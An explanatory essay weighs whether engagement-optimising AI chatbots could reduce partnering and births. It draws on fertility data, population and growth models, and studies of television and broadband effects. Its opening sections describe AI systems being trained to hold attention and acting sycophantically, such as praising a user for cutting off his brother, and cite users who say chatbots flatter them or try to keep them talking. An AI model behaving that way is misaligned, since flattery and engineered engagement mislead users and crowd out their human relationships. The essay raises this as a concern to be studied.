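# Engagement-optimising AI and its possible effects on partnering, births and social life

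## What is the concern, and which facts does it start from?

Engagement-optimising AI is artificial intelligence that its makers select or train, on purpose or as a side effect, to increase engagement, meaning measured use of a product, such as clicks, minutes, messages and return visits. A familiar example is the software that picks the next video in a social media feed, and conversational systems such as ChatGPT may be becoming another. The concern is that these systems take up time and attention that people would otherwise give to one another, and that fewer couples form and fewer children are born as a result, too slowly for any single user to notice. Economists have asked much the same question about television, home internet and smartphones, for which they have birth records to work with. No study has yet measured an effect of AI on birth rates. Chatbots could add to the present decline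 in births but cannot have started it, because it was decades old when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

Set out as an argument, the concern has four steps:

1. Commercial and training pressures push AI products towards holding people's attention.
2. Some of the attention that these products hold would otherwise have gone to other people (this is displacement).
3. People who have less contact with others form fewer couples and have fewer children.
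4. The sum of these losses is large enough to matter for a society's future.

Each step of the argument can fail on its own. If a company trains a chatbot to hold attention but the extra hours people spend on it replace time spent watching television, the second claim is false and the argument fails. People may also see less of their friends and still meet partners. Researchers can check the first claim against how companies train and select their models, the second by randomly assigning AI use, and the third by comparing places that received a technology early with places that received it late. The fourth is mostly population arithmetic, but it ends with a value judgement.

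The effect on births is roughly the extra hours spent with AI, multiplied by the hours of human contact lost per hour of AI, multiplied by the births lost per hour of contact lost. If any of these is zero, there is no effect. But the individual effects need not be large. If one woman in twenty has one child fewer than she otherwise would have had, the average falls by 0.05 children per woman, and reading chat logs would not reveal the change.

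### AI products and the people who use them

Engagement measures only how much people use a product. Someone who sends a chatbot forty messages in an evening and comes back at breakfast scores higher than someone who gets a good answer in a minute and closes the window, regardless of which of them is better off. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to affirm a user's views or actions whether or not they deserve it, might raise engagement. Suppose a man writes that he has stopped speaking to his brother over a small unpaid debt, and the model congratulates him on his firmness. He may like the answer and return for more.

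An AI companion is a conversational AI system that someone uses as a friend, confidant or romantic partner, whether or not a company sold it as one. For example, ChatGPT is an AI companion to a student who tells it about her day every night and thinks of it as a friend, but not to her flatmate who uses it to debug code.

The share of people who use an AI companion depends heavily on the definition. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) puts it at 27% of American adults who use the internet. YouGov interviewed 4,268 such adults for the Center between 18 and 22 May 2026, according to Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’*. The Center counted anyone who, in the past six months, had used a language model for at least one of seven purposes: amusement, sharing thoughts and experiences, advice on personal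 matters, company when lonely, talking about feelings, roleplay, or romantic chat. Amusement is by far the most common of these, and it is enough on its own to qualify someone as a companion user. Narrower definitions give much smaller figures. The last column of the table multiplies the Center's percentages by 27%.

| Who counts as a companion user | Share of the Center's companion users | Share of US adult internet users |
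|---|---|---|
| Anyone with at least one of the seven purposes | 100% | 27% |
| Used AI for amusement or entertainment | 66% | about 18% |
| Considers the AI a friend | 31% | about 8% |
| Used AI when feeling lonely | 20% | about 5% |
| Used AI for romantic chat | 9% | about 2% |

The number of people who use an AI as a confidant is harder to estimate. About 39% of the group had told an AI things they would not tell other people. Together with those who call an AI a friend, they make up at least a tenth of adult internet users, and nearly a fifth if the two sets hardly overlap.

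The same survey can be used to estimate how many people use AI assistants for any purpose. Daily users make up 36% of the companion group, and 66% of all daily users belong to that group, so about 15% of adult internet users use an assistant daily (0.36 × 27% ÷ 0.66). The same calculation for less frequent use gives about 35% who use one at least a few times a week and about 56% at least a few times a year. These estimates come from rounded percentages for one country and could easily be off by a few percentage points.

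Companion use in the Center's broad sense is most common between the ages of 18 and 49, at 36% to 38%, which covers nearly all the years when people find partners and have children. Most of it happens on general-purpose products. In the past six months, 83% of these users had used ChatGPT, while 8% had used Character.AI, a service built around companionship. If AI does affect social life, the training of ordinary assistants therefore probably matters more than the design of specialist companion apps. In the Imagining the Digital Future Center survey, 35% of companion users said that their chatbot at times agreed with them too much, and 27% said that it at times wanted to keep them talking. These figures reflect users' impressions and don't measure what the models do.

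### How demographers count births

The usual measure is the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have over her life at the current year's birth rates for each age. *Births* (Hamilton, Osterman and Gregory, 2026), the provisional count from the US National Center for Health Statistics, lists American births per 1,000 women in 2025 by five-year age group: 11.7 at ages 15–19, 52.2 at 20–24, 85.6 at 25–29, 96.2 at 30–34, 55.1 at 35–39 and 12.8 at 40–44. Mothers under 15 and over 44 together add about one more, which brings the sum of the rates to 314.8. A woman spends five years in each group, so 1,000 women who lived through all of them at these rates would have 5 × 314.8 = 1,574 children, or 1.57 each.

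Replacement level is the total fertility rate at which each generation replaces itself. It is about 2.1 where few children die, and higher where more do. It exceeds two because slightly more boys than girls are born and some girls die before they can have children. At a rate of 2.1, 100 women have 210 children, of whom about 102 are girls, and about 100 of those girls live long enough to have children themselves.

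The total fertility rate can mislead because no woman lives her whole life under a single year's birth rates. It mixes changes in when people have children (tempo) with changes in how many they eventually have (quantum). Suppose every woman in a country has exactly two children, but the age at which women have them rises by a tenth of a year every year. Only nine years' worth of births then take place over ten calendar years, so the total fertility rate is 1.8 for as long as the delay continues, even though each woman still has two children.

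In France, the national statistics office (Insee, 2026) found that women born up to 1985 mostly postponed births. They had fewer children by 30 than earlier generations but still averaged at least two by 50. For women born later, Insee's projections point to fewer children over their lives, which would be a change in quantum. This difference matters for claims about technology because a device that delays births by two years can look the same in the annual figures for a decade as one that prevents them. Geruso and Spears (2026), in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, note that government policies to raise births can likewise change the yearly rate a good deal while barely changing how many children women have in total.

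### Where birth rates stand

The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* puts global fertility at 2.25 births per woman, down from 3.31 in 1990. That figure may already be out of date. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick judge that humanity is likely below replacement as of 2026, in an abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026). Their replacement threshold for the world is nearer 2.20 than 2.1 because child mortality is higher in poor countries, as Aris (2026) explains in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*. The UN's central projection has fertility falling below replacement two decades from now. One piece of evidence against the UN's projections is that 37 countries recently recorded about 1.65 million fewer births than it had projected for them, a shortfall of 9.3%.

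The fertility rate was 1.57 in the United States in 2025 and 1.61 in France in 2024, well above the European Union's average of 1.34. China's rate for 2025 was an estimated 0.96, according to Asia Society's *China 5*, after births fell from 9.54 million to 7.92 million in one year. Some of that drop reflected the end of a temporary boost from the Year of the Dragon, but the longer-term decline is also steep. BOFIT's *China’s birth rate fell to a record low last year* (2026) records 14.7 million births in 2019.

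In South Korea, by contrast, the total fertility rate rose by 0.05 to 0.80 in 2025, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's births rise 6.7% to 254,300 in 2025* (2026). It reached 0.9 in the third quarter of 2026, and births over the first nine months were up 14.3% on the year before, according to The Korea Times' *Births in Korea jump 12.2% in September, fastest nine-month growth on record* (2026). The ministry responsible for statistics attributes the increase to more marriages, a larger population in their thirties and warmer attitudes to having children. A larger population in their thirties raises the number of births but should have little effect on the total fertility rate, which already adjusts for the number of women at each age. The rest of the rise could reflect people having more children over their lifetimes (a quantum effect) or couples catching up on births they had put off.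 The rate rose while chatbots were spreading, so any downward effect of AI has been too weak, or is still too slow, to show in the national total.

### An old decline that changed pace

Most of the fall in fertility came before the smartphone. Geruso and Spears put the world average at about 5 births per woman in 1950, and roughly three-fifths of the drop since then had happened by 1990. In what is now the European Union, the rate was 2.57 in 1960, according to FRED's *Fertility Rate, Total for the European Union*. Eurostat's *Fertility statistics* describes a steady decline there from the mid-1960s to the turn of the century.

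The United States is the clearest case of a later break. In *Is the iPhone Birth Control?*, Myers and Hooper (2026) report that the general fertility rate (births per 1,000 women aged 15 to 44) stayed between 65 and 70 from 1980 to 2007, then fell 22% to 54 by 2024. Birth rates fell by 70% at ages 15–19, 47% at 20–24 and 7% at 30–34, but rose by 14% at 35–39. Even the teenage birth rate was already falling before 2007, though more slowly. Figures from Hamilton and colleagues imply that it fell by about 2.5% a year between 1991 and 2007 and by nearly 7% a year from 2007 to 2025.

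Other countries show a similar but less clear pattern. *How smartphone use is linked to falling birth rates* (Kunert) reports that the economists Nathan Hudson and Hernan Moscoso Boedo found a downward kink in teenage births from around 2007 in many of the 128 countries they studied, which they link to smartphones. *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (Ciganda, Morini and colleagues, 2026) reports that 55 countries and territories had recorded a total fertility rate under 1.5 by 2006, and 89 by 2023.

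The 2007 date for the downturn is uncertain. A severe recession began at almost the same time as the iPhone's release. Fernández-Villaverde, in a summary quoted in Pielke's *The Global Fertility Crisis is Worse than You Think*, dates the worldwide acceleration in fertility decline to around 2014. Ciganda and colleagues note that annual fertility rates in much of Europe had risen during the 2000s largely because the postponement of births had slowed. A downturn after 2007 therefore partly reflects changes in the timing of births.

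### Rival explanations

Myers and Hooper argue that any explanation of the American break must involve a change that was large enough, began around 2007 and reached nearly every social group. The usual explanations each have trouble meeting at least one of these conditions. The recession fits the date, but births kept falling through the long expansion that followed. Better contraception fits the teenage figures well, and a Wall Street Journal report carried by To Vima links the teenage decline to public-health campaigns and longer-acting contraceptives. The fall is also sharpest in unintended births, although the same would be expected if young people simply met less often. Longer education for women delays motherhood, yet Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick find the world's recent decline concentrated among poorer and less educated women. They conclude that no common explanation fits, and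 conjecture that modern life makes it harder to have a third child and easier to have none. Many parents and would-be parents point to housing and childcare costs. In a United Nations survey of 14,000 people, described in Gulf News' *Global fertility crisis*, the obstacles included living costs, insecure work and housing, and the lack of a suitable partner. But births have also fallen sharply in the Nordic countries, despite their childcare and parental leave. Melissa Kearney and Phillip Levine, two economists who have tested many of these factors on American data, concluded in 2025 that the decline reflects a shift in priorities, with younger generations wanting different things from adult life. A strong version of this explanation is hard to reconcile with German surveys, in which women still want 1.76 children on average, while they have 1.35, according to figures Kunert cites. Kearney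 and Levine include email, the iPhone and social media, alongside inequality and deindustrialisation, among the shocks that may have changed those priorities, but leave open how much each contributed.

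## How much would it matter if births stayed low?

If a country's total fertility rate stays at 1.4 and the replacement rate is 2.1, each generation is two-thirds the size of the one before (1.4 ÷ 2.1). After three generations, or about ninety years, births fall to 30% of their original number. At South Korea's 2024 rate of 0.75, each generation is 36% the size of the one before, and births fall to less than 5% of their original number after three generations. The table shows the same calculation for several rates, assuming no migration and 30 years between generations.

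| Steady fertility rate | Births after one generation (start = 100) | After two | After three | Long-run change per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57 (United States, 2025) | 75 | 56 | 42 | −1.0% |
| 1.40 | 67 | 44 | 30 | −1.3% |
| 0.96 (China, 2025) | 46 | 21 | 10 | −2.6% |
| 0.75 (South Korea, 2024) | 36 | 13 | 5 | −3.4% |

Small differences in fertility also compound. If one woman in twenty had one fewer child, American births would fall to 38% of today's level after three generations, instead of 42%.

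Migration can hide much of this in a single country. German citizens had 1.23 children per woman in 2024, and KfW's *Deutschland schrumpft* (2026) calculates that 100 of them would have 62 children, 38 grandchildren and 23 great-grandchildren. Yet over 40% of pupils in German schools are immigrants or have an immigrant parent. The world as a whole can't gain people through migration, although its population will keep growing for a while because so many people are now young. Aris reports that Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect it to peak at about 9 billion around 2056. The UN expects a peak of 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

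### Workers and retired people

A population that shrinks because of low births also becomes older. In a hypothetical country where everyone works from 20 to 65 and dies at 85, steady births would produce 45 year-groups of workers and 20 of pensioners, or 2.25 workers per pensioner. If the fertility rate stayed at 1.4 for a long time, each year-group would be smaller than the one before, and the ratio would fall to about 1.5. At a fertility rate of 0.75, it would fall to 0.8, so pensioners would outnumber workers.

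However, workers support children too, and there are fewer children when births are low. If we count everyone under 20 as a dependant along with the retired, the number of workers per dependant falls only from 1.13 to 1.04 at a fertility rate of 1.4, though it falls to 0.72 at a rate of 0.75. Collins and Page (2018), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, found something similar when they projected Europe's population to 2100. They projected 2.0 people of working age for each person over 65 with higher fertility, and 1.7 with lower fertility. When they also counted children under 15 as dependants, the ratio was 1.0 in both cases.

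Much of the coming ageing is already determined, because nearly everyone who will be working or retired in 2045 is alive now. In countries with falling populations, the share of people aged 65 and over will rise from 17.3% in 2025 to 30.9% in 2050, according to the IMF's *The Debate over Falling Fertility* (2025). A fall in births that began today would at first leave workers with fewer children to support, and would start to shrink the workforce only about twenty years later.

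### Would low fertility correct itself?

All this assumes that the birth rate stays low, but natural selection might raise it. People from large families tend to have more children than average, so people inclined to have many children should make up a larger share of each new generation.

Collins and Page built this into the UN's projection method. The UN assumed that fertility, once low, drifts around a long-term average. Collins and Page instead assumed that it moves towards the size of family in which the average child grows up. Each generation, it moves a fraction of the way equal to the heritability of fertility (the share of the differences between people that genes account for), which they put at 0.3. The average child's family is always larger than the average woman's, because large families contain more of the children. Collins and Page assumed that family sizes follow a Poisson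 distribution, which makes the difference exactly one child. Their model therefore adds 0.3 children per woman every generation, however low fertility starts. It projects a world fertility rate of 2.21 at the end of this century, against 1.82 by the UN's method, and a population of 12.4 billion instead of 11.3 billion.

So far the forecast looks poor. The UN's latest estimate of the world fertility rate, 2.25, is already close to what Collins and Page expected for 2100. In *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022) object that the model implies ever-rising fertility in developed countries, where fertility had fallen over the previous half century.

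Inheritance may also be weaker than the model assumes. In developed countries, people have about 4% more children by the age of 40 or later for each extra sibling they have, according to *Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing in Developed Countries*. At a fertility rate of 1.5, that is 0.06 of a child, which suggests that inheritance would raise the rate by very roughly 0.06 per generation, not 0.3. Collins and Page cite a Danish result that looks stronger. Among people born in 1968–69, the 8.8% with four or more siblings had 15.1% of the cohort's births by the end of 1994. But they were only 25 or 26 by then, so the figure may partly reflect people from large families having children earlier.

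Even a group with high fertility can shrink if too many of its children leave it. According to Arenberg and colleagues, a group without recruits from outside declines whenever p × F is below 1, where F is the number of daughters each woman has and p is the share of those daughters who keep their mothers' habits. With 1.2 daughters per woman and 80% of them keeping those habits, the product is 0.96. In their full example, a quarter of the daughters of low-fertility women adopt the high-fertility group's habits, but the population still declines by about 1% a generation.

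High-fertility groups are also having fewer children than they used to. Arenberg and colleagues found that women were having fewer children by age 30 in 46 of the 48 mostly developing countries they studied. In India the number fell in each of 16 groups defined by region, religion, education and rural or urban residence. Religious Americans have more children than other Americans, but the average fell by about 20% in both groups between the cohorts born in the 1940s and the 1970s.

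In 2014, Kolk, Cownden and Enquist modelled the opposing effects of inheritance and culture on fertility. In their model, a new way of life with few children spreads quickly among people who were already open to it. Those who want large families regardless then become a larger share of each generation, and fertility recovers. Fertility stays low only if new ways of life that discourage childbearing keep appearing, according to the Royal Society's *A fertile future?*.

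New ways of life have kept arriving, and AI companionship could be another. Collins and Page mention robotics, AI and highly attractive virtual reality as developments that could upset their projection. One of them has since accepted, in a comment on Overcoming Bias, that it is a fair question whether fertility will rise back above replacement. Selection probably does raise fertility, but too slowly to have stopped the world rate from falling by more than one child per woman between 1990 and the UN's latest estimate. A late recovery would also leave the population permanently smaller. In *Long-term population projections*, delaying the return to replacement by 30 years reduces the eventual stable population by about 19%.

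### Fewer people, fewer ideas

A shrinking population might hurt even a country that copes well with ageing. Jones (2022) argues in *The End of Economic Growth?* that it could stop living standards from rising. He reasons that any number of people can use the same idea, such as a recipe, whereas only one person can eat a given loaf of bread. Living standards therefore depend on the total stock of ideas, which grows faster when more people are looking for new ones.

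In the simplest version of the model, knowledge grows at a rate proportional to the population:

growth rate of knowledge = α × N

Here N is the number of people and α is a constant. If N never changes, knowledge and income per person grow at a steady rate forever. But if the population shrinks at a rate η, growth fades at the same rate. Growth that starts at g falls to g × e^(−ηt) after t years, and total future growth is g/η. Income per person therefore levels off at e^(g/η) times its current level. If g and η are both 1% a year, it levels off at e, or about 2.7, times today's income. A decline of 1% a year corresponds to a steady fertility rate of about 1.56, close to the current American rate.

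Jones then allows for ideas becoming harder to find as knowledge accumulates, as the evidence he uses suggests they do. With the same 1% figures, income levels off only 60% to 90% above today's. In this outcome, which he calls the Empty Planet result, the people who remain are richer than we are, but their living standards have almost stopped improving and the population is shrinking towards zero. If societies also forgot things at a steady rate, living standards would fall. Growth stops because the population keeps shrinking. A small but stable population would go on having ideas and would grow richer without limit, though more and more slowly.

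Jones also finds that if a society waits too long to raise its birth rate, even the best possible policy leads to the Empty Planet, because by then each additional person adds too little to existing knowledge. In his main example, the population shrinks by 0.5% a year, and it becomes too late when productivity growth has slowed to 0.1%. By his equations, an economy growing at 1% would take about 240 years to slow that much. On these numbers, a few decades of low births would leave a society far from that point.

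The result depends on the assumption that ideas come from people, so that the number of new ideas rises and falls with the population. Jones argues that more education could make up for fewer people only for a while, unless each generation gained more than the last from the same years of schooling. Machines that do research are a much more serious challenge to the assumption, and he lists AI among the developments that could keep living standards rising. If N counts artificial researchers as well as human ones, it can grow while the population shrinks.

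How much this helps depends on what is left for people to do. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, model an economy in which machines gradually take over tasks in both production and research. The tasks are "weak links", meaning that output cannot exceed what the scarcest task allows. A laboratory with unlimited computing is still limited by the one step that needs a human. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If it makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, growth explodes around 2060, once the last weak links are gone. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a rival model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. In *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026), output can outpace a falling population if research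 is productive enough.

These economists disagree over a matter of decades, while the stagnation Jones describes takes a century or more to set in, so even on the slow path AI has a long time to take over the remaining steps of research. I would not base the case against attention-holding AI on ideas lost to a smaller population, because the technology that might lower births may also replace the researchers who would have been born.

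### Is a smaller population a loss?

The economists Dean Spears and Michael Geruso make a broader case in their book *After the Spike* (2025). They expect world population to reach about 10 billion within a few decades and then fall steeply, and they argue that "a stabilized world population would be better, overall, than a depopulating future" (quoted in Morris's review of the book). Much as Jones does, they argue that more people have meant more discoveries and better lives. They also think that lives have value in themselves, so a future with far fewer good lives would lack something valuable even if everyone in it were comfortable. They want to protect reproductive freedom, and they don't claim to know how to raise birth rates again.

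Spears and Geruso argue, in a New York Times article quoted on the website for their book After the Spike, that falling birth rates will not solve today's environmental problems. Fewer people would produce fewer emissions, but even on the lower forecast, world population keeps rising until about 2056, and a child born in 2030 will do most of their consuming after 2050. If emissions per person are still high in 2100, a smaller population will help, but much of the damage will already have happened.

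Societies can also adapt, for instance by raising the retirement age. In the imaginary country above, with fertility at 1.4, raising it from 65 to just over 70 would restore the original 2.25 workers per pensioner. With fertility at 0.75, people would have to work until about 76, which is much less plausible when they die at 85. The speed of the decline matters too. Scientific American's *What Falling Global Birth Rates Really Mean for the Future* reports that Mexican women had about seven children each in 1970 and 1.6 in 2023. Very large generations there will therefore retire on the work of much smaller ones. Still, governments know how to change a pension age, and it is less clear that they know how to raise fertility. Singapore's fertility rate fell from 1.24 to 0.87 in a decade, and its government is now committing close to S$7 billion a year to marriage and parenthood.

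The deepest disagreement is over whether it matters that some people never come to exist. On one view, an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for somebody. A child who is never conceived misses nothing, so a shrinking population is a loss only to the people who live through it. On this view, it is hard to explain why it would be wrong to create a child whose life would be nothing but pain, unless one treats suffering and happiness differently. On the opposite view, every additional happy life is a gain. This implies that an enormous population with lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller one that flourishes, which philosophers call the Repugnant Conclusion. On both views, the losses of living people matter, including those of people who wanted children and did not have them.

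### Unwanted births, wanted children and total numbers

A fall in the birth rate can be both good and bad. The 70% fall in American teenage births since 2007 has by itself lowered the total fertility rate by about 0.14 births per woman. Many teenage pregnancies are unintended, and some of the women who avoided one will have children later, when they want them. If smartphones or AI reduced births only in this way, few people would consider it harmful.

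People having fewer children than they want is a separate concern. BiB, the German federal institute for population research, reported in 2026 that the gap between the number of children German women want and the number they have had doubled to 0.41. Its family survey shows that most people still want children but fewer are having them. Some of the missing births may only be delayed, so the gap does not show how many women will end up with fewer children than they wanted.

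However, BiB (2026) links postponing parenthood to infertility and pregnancy loss, and Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung notes that people underestimate how quickly fertility declines with age. A technology that only made couples form later would therefore still prevent some wanted births.

The gap between desired and actual births also may not show a change in what people want. Thompson reports in *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think* that the share of young Chinese women who want no children rose from about 5% in 2012 to 47% in 2023. BFS reports that Swiss surveys also show a declining wish for children. If AI made family life seem less appealing, desired and actual births could fall together, leaving the gap unchanged. Whether that would count as harm depends on how people came to change their minds.

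A population can shrink even if people have all the children they want. If German women had the 1.76 children they hope for, births after three generations would be 59% of today's, compared with 27% at the present birth rate.

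## What did television and home internet do to births, marriage and community life?

Television reached most countries town by town, which lets researchers test whether an entertainment technology changes how many children people have. Households have little say over when a transmitter goes up nearby, so researchers can treat the spread of the signal as a natural experiment, in which circumstances outside their control expose some people to a technology before others. Comparing television owners with everyone else would be misleading, because owners tend to be richer and more urban, and such people have fewer children anyway.

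Suppose a television signal reaches Northtown in 1980 and Southtown in 1990. Between 1979 and 1985, yearly births per 100 women fall from 12 to 9 in Northtown and from 11 to 9 in Southtown. Births fall by 3 in the town with television and by 2 in the town without it, so the estimated effect of television is one fewer birth per 100 women per year. Northtown's higher starting point doesn't bias the estimate, because the method compares changes in births. The method assumes that births would have changed by the same amount in both towns without television, which economists call the parallel trends assumption.

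Nobody can observe what would have happened without television, but researchers can check whether the towns followed similar trends before 1980. They can also run a placebo test by pretending that the signal arrived in, say, 1975 and checking whether the method finds an effect before the broadcasts began.

### Small families on the screen

*Soap Operas and Fertility* (La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea, 2008) applied this method to Brazil, where the total fertility rate fell from 5.8 in 1970 to 2.9 in 1991, although the government ran no programme to lower it. Over the same years, the television network Rede Globo spread from 4 of the country's 3,659 census areas to 3,147. Its novelas, evening soap operas that could draw 60 to 80 million viewers, featured very small families. In the 115 novelas that Globo showed in its two most popular slots between 1965 and 1999, 72% of the leading female characters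 aged 50 or under had no children and 21% had one. The families were small partly because a plot usually revolved around four or five of them, and writers could not keep track of large ones.

La Ferrara and colleagues compared each area with itself before and after Globo's signal came, and found that the signal was associated with about 0.03 fewer children per woman. The raw gap between women in areas with the signal and women elsewhere was ten times as large, at 0.3 children, because Globo had reached the more developed, lower-fertility parts of Brazil first.

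Even 0.03 understates the effect, because it is based on all the children a woman has ever had, including those born long before she could watch Globo. Birth histories from the 1991 census are a better measure. In any given year, a woman in an area with the signal was 0.6 percentage points less likely to give birth, 6% below the average and comparable to the effect of two more years of schooling. A 6% reduction in Brazil's 1980 fertility rate of 4.4 is about 0.26 children per woman, or roughly a tenth of the decline between 1970 and 1991.

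Globo had no detectable effect on births among women under 25, but it lowered the chance of a birth by 8% at ages 25–34 and 11% at 35–44. Women were therefore stopping earlier rather than starting later, which suggests that they had fewer children in total.

There is fairly good evidence that Globo did not simply go first to places where births were about to fall anyway. Governments handed out broadcasting licences largely as political favours, and births did not start to fall in an area until the signal arrived. Future arrivals did not predict current births, nor did a signal in neighbouring areas. Something else that lowers births could still have reached each area in the same year as Globo, but only if the controls for household wealth, education and medical staff all missed it.

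Television can affect births by changing what viewers want or know (a content effect) or by taking up time they would have spent on other things, including each other (a time effect). Evidence from Brazil favours a content effect. The arrival of the country's second network, SBT, had no significant effect on births. SBT relied on shows imported from Mexico and the United States, which Brazilians did not generally see as realistic portraits of their own society. Globo's viewers did pay attention to its characters. The Inter-American Development Bank's *Brazilian soap operas shown to impact social behaviors* reports that the chance of an area's 20 most popular baby names including a character from that year's novelas was 33% in areas that received Globo and 8.5% in areas that did not.

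The comparison with SBT is limited evidence against an effect of viewing time alone, since a second channel may add little viewing time in a town that already has Globo. Stronger evidence is that births fell most among women close in age to the main female characters. Watching takes the same amount of time whatever the heroine's age, so viewing time alone could not easily explain that pattern.

Jensen and Oster's *The Power of TV* (2009) also found fewer births after cable television arrived in rural India. It used a survey of 2,700 households in 180 villages, conducted in each of three years from 2001. Women in villages that gained cable reported more autonomy and less tolerance of wife-beating, and some of these changes were as large as the effect of about five years of education. Births fell mainly because women left longer gaps between them. This may be only a change in timing, and a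 three-year survey can't show whether these women had smaller families in the end.

The main doubt about the Indian study is its size. Only 21 villages gained cable during the survey, while 91 had it throughout and 68 never had it. Iversen and Palmer-Jones (2018), in *All You Need is Cable TV?*, reproduced most of the results from the original data, then simulated surveys of the same design. They found that such a survey would usually miss effects of a realistic size. That makes a positive finding more likely to be false, and if the effect is real, the estimate probably exaggerates it. They were also suspicious that attitudes changed in the same year cable arrived, which could mean that something else was changing in those villages.

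Brazil and India also differ in who responded to television. In Brazil, Globo's effect on births was strongest in poorer and less educated households. In India, Iversen and Palmer-Jones found almost no effect of cable on the attitudes of women with no schooling, who made up 54% of the sample. These women watched much less television, which may fully explain the result.

### A reality show about teenage mothers

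The most disputed study in this literature, Kearney and Levine's *Media Influences on Social Outcomes* (2015), examines *16 and Pregnant*, an MTV reality series that followed American teenagers through pregnancy and early motherhood. The series launched nationwide in June 2009, so Kearney and Levine could not compare areas that received it earlier with areas that received it later. They instead compared television markets by how popular MTV already was, and found that teenage births fell further after the launch where more young people had been watching the channel. They estimate that the series reduced teenage births by 4.3% and accounted for 24% of the overall decline over the period they studied.

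The economists Jaeger, Joyce and Kaestner reran the analysis and reproduced every result, but they rejected the parallel trends assumption behind it. The same method, applied to older birth records, produced an "effect" years before the programme existed. Kearney and Levine (2016), in *Does Reality TV Induce Real Effects?*, accept that a placebo test fails for 2002 to 2007, but reply that teenage births declined in line with an existing trend in those years and dropped suddenly in 2009.

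They also run their own placebo test, as if the series had begun in early 2008. It gives an estimate of −1.3, against −3.6 for the real launch, and they count it as a pass because the estimate is not statistically different from zero. But the standard error is 1.7, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −4.6 to +2.0. The test therefore can't rule out a false effect as large as the one they attribute to the programme.

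In *Did Reality TV Really Cause a Decline in Teenage Childbearing?*, a later version of their critique, Jaeger and his co-authors report that the effect disappears once markets with different ethnic make-up or unemployment can follow different trends. They also challenged the proposed mechanism. Kearney and Levine had found that the series was followed by more Google searches and tweets about birth control and abortion. In *Tweet Sixteen and Pregnant*, Jaeger, Joyce and Kaestner report that this link is insignificant or even negative once the analysis includes periods without new episodes. The series may well have put some teenagers off pregnancy, as many tweets at the time suggest, but the 4.3% estimate is not robust enough to rely on.

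### The hours that viewing takes

If television lowered births by keeping couples apart, it should also have reduced how often they had sex. Lucas and Wilson (2019), in *Does Television Kill Your Sex Life?*, tested this with household surveys of 3.8 million people in 80 low- and middle-income countries from 1986 to 2016. About half lived in a home with a television, and 30% had had sex in the past week. The table shows, in percentage points, how much less likely people with a television were to have had sex in the past week, after different adjustments. All the estimates compare people within the same country.

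| What the comparison adjusts for | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Country and survey year only | −2.5 | −1.8 |
| Also the number of other household goods | −4.3 | −1.4 |
| Knowledge of reproductive health instead | −4.8 | −5.3 |
| Both, plus age, marriage, schooling, urban residence and month | −1.7 | 0.0 |

For men and women together, the fullest comparison shows a reduction of 1.7 points, or about 6%. Lucas and Wilson treat this as the largest reduction television could have caused, because people who want less sex may be more likely to buy a television. This holds only if the remaining biases all exaggerate the effect.

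There are two reasons to suspect that even 6% is too high. First, the estimate for men is zero, and it is just as precise as the estimate for women. If couples were watching television instead of having sex, both partners should report less sex. Second, women in homes with a refrigerator also report less sex, although a refrigerator doesn't take up a couple's time. Lucas and Wilson suggest that women in such homes may have more power to decide, and they find that women in homes with a television take part in more household decisions. If they are right, owning a television may partly be a sign of a certain kind of household.

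Births would in any case fall by less than sex does, because a couple who have sex slightly less often will usually still conceive, a little later. Lucas and Wilson also mention a large power cut in Zanzibar that raised births for a short time, which sounds like a time effect in reverse. But the power cut put out the lights and stopped some people's work as well as switching off their televisions, so we can't tell which of these mattered.

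This evidence gives only weak support to the broader concern about technologies that hold attention. Television's best-documented effect on births came from the stories in its programmes, and no one has yet shown that the time people spent watching made much difference.

### Broadband, births and marriage

Home internet is harder to classify than television because people can use it to watch films but also to find a partner, read about contraception or work from home. *Offline effects of online connecting* (Guldi and Herbst, 2016) studies how broadband affected births among American teenagers between 1999 and 2007, when fast connections spread rapidly. Broadband could change how many potential partners a teenager can reach, which might raise births. It could also give teenagers more information, about contraception for instance, which would probably lower them. The paper compares changes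 in teenage births with the local spread of broadband and finds that broadband lowered births overall, accounting for at least 7% of the decline in the teenage birth rate over those years.

The main doubt is that broadband was also associated with economic growth and more employment, as Guldi and Herbst themselves note. Better local prospects can lead teenagers to avoid pregnancy even if they learn nothing online.

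Broadband seems to have raised marriage rates among Americans aged 21 to 30. Bellou (2015), in *The impact of Internet diffusion on marriage rates*, found this effect by comparing the timing of broadband adoption across the United States. The internet lets people search through many more possible partners than they would meet through friends or at work, and differences in the effect between groups suggest this mattered most to people with few suitable partners nearby. Bellou also found some signs that the internet was replacing introductions by family and friends. One weakness is that adoption is partly a choice, so places where many households sign up early may also be places where young people's lives are changing in other ways. The rise could also mean that some couples married sooner, without more people marrying in the end.

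The German evidence most clearly contradicts the idea that home internet keeps people from having children. Billari, Giuntella and Stella (2019), in *Does broadband Internet affect fertility?*, used a long-running survey that records people's birth histories. They relied on differences in the old telephone network that made fast connections hard to get in some places for reasons unrelated to family life, because people who choose to get broadband early may differ from everyone else. Broadband raised births among highly educated women aged 25 to 45, and county-level fertility figures were consistent with this. It also led more women to work from home or part-time, and increased both the time people spent with their children and their satisfaction with life.

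Billari and colleagues conclude that broadband helped educated women combine a career with motherhood, but did not help less educated women, whose jobs are harder to do from home. This would explain the pattern, but an effect found in only one part of the population is more likely to be due to chance than one found across the whole population. Broadband also did little to raise Germany's total fertility rate, which had been stable at around 1.35 for several years, according to N-IUSSP's *Does broadband Internet affect fertility in Germany?*.

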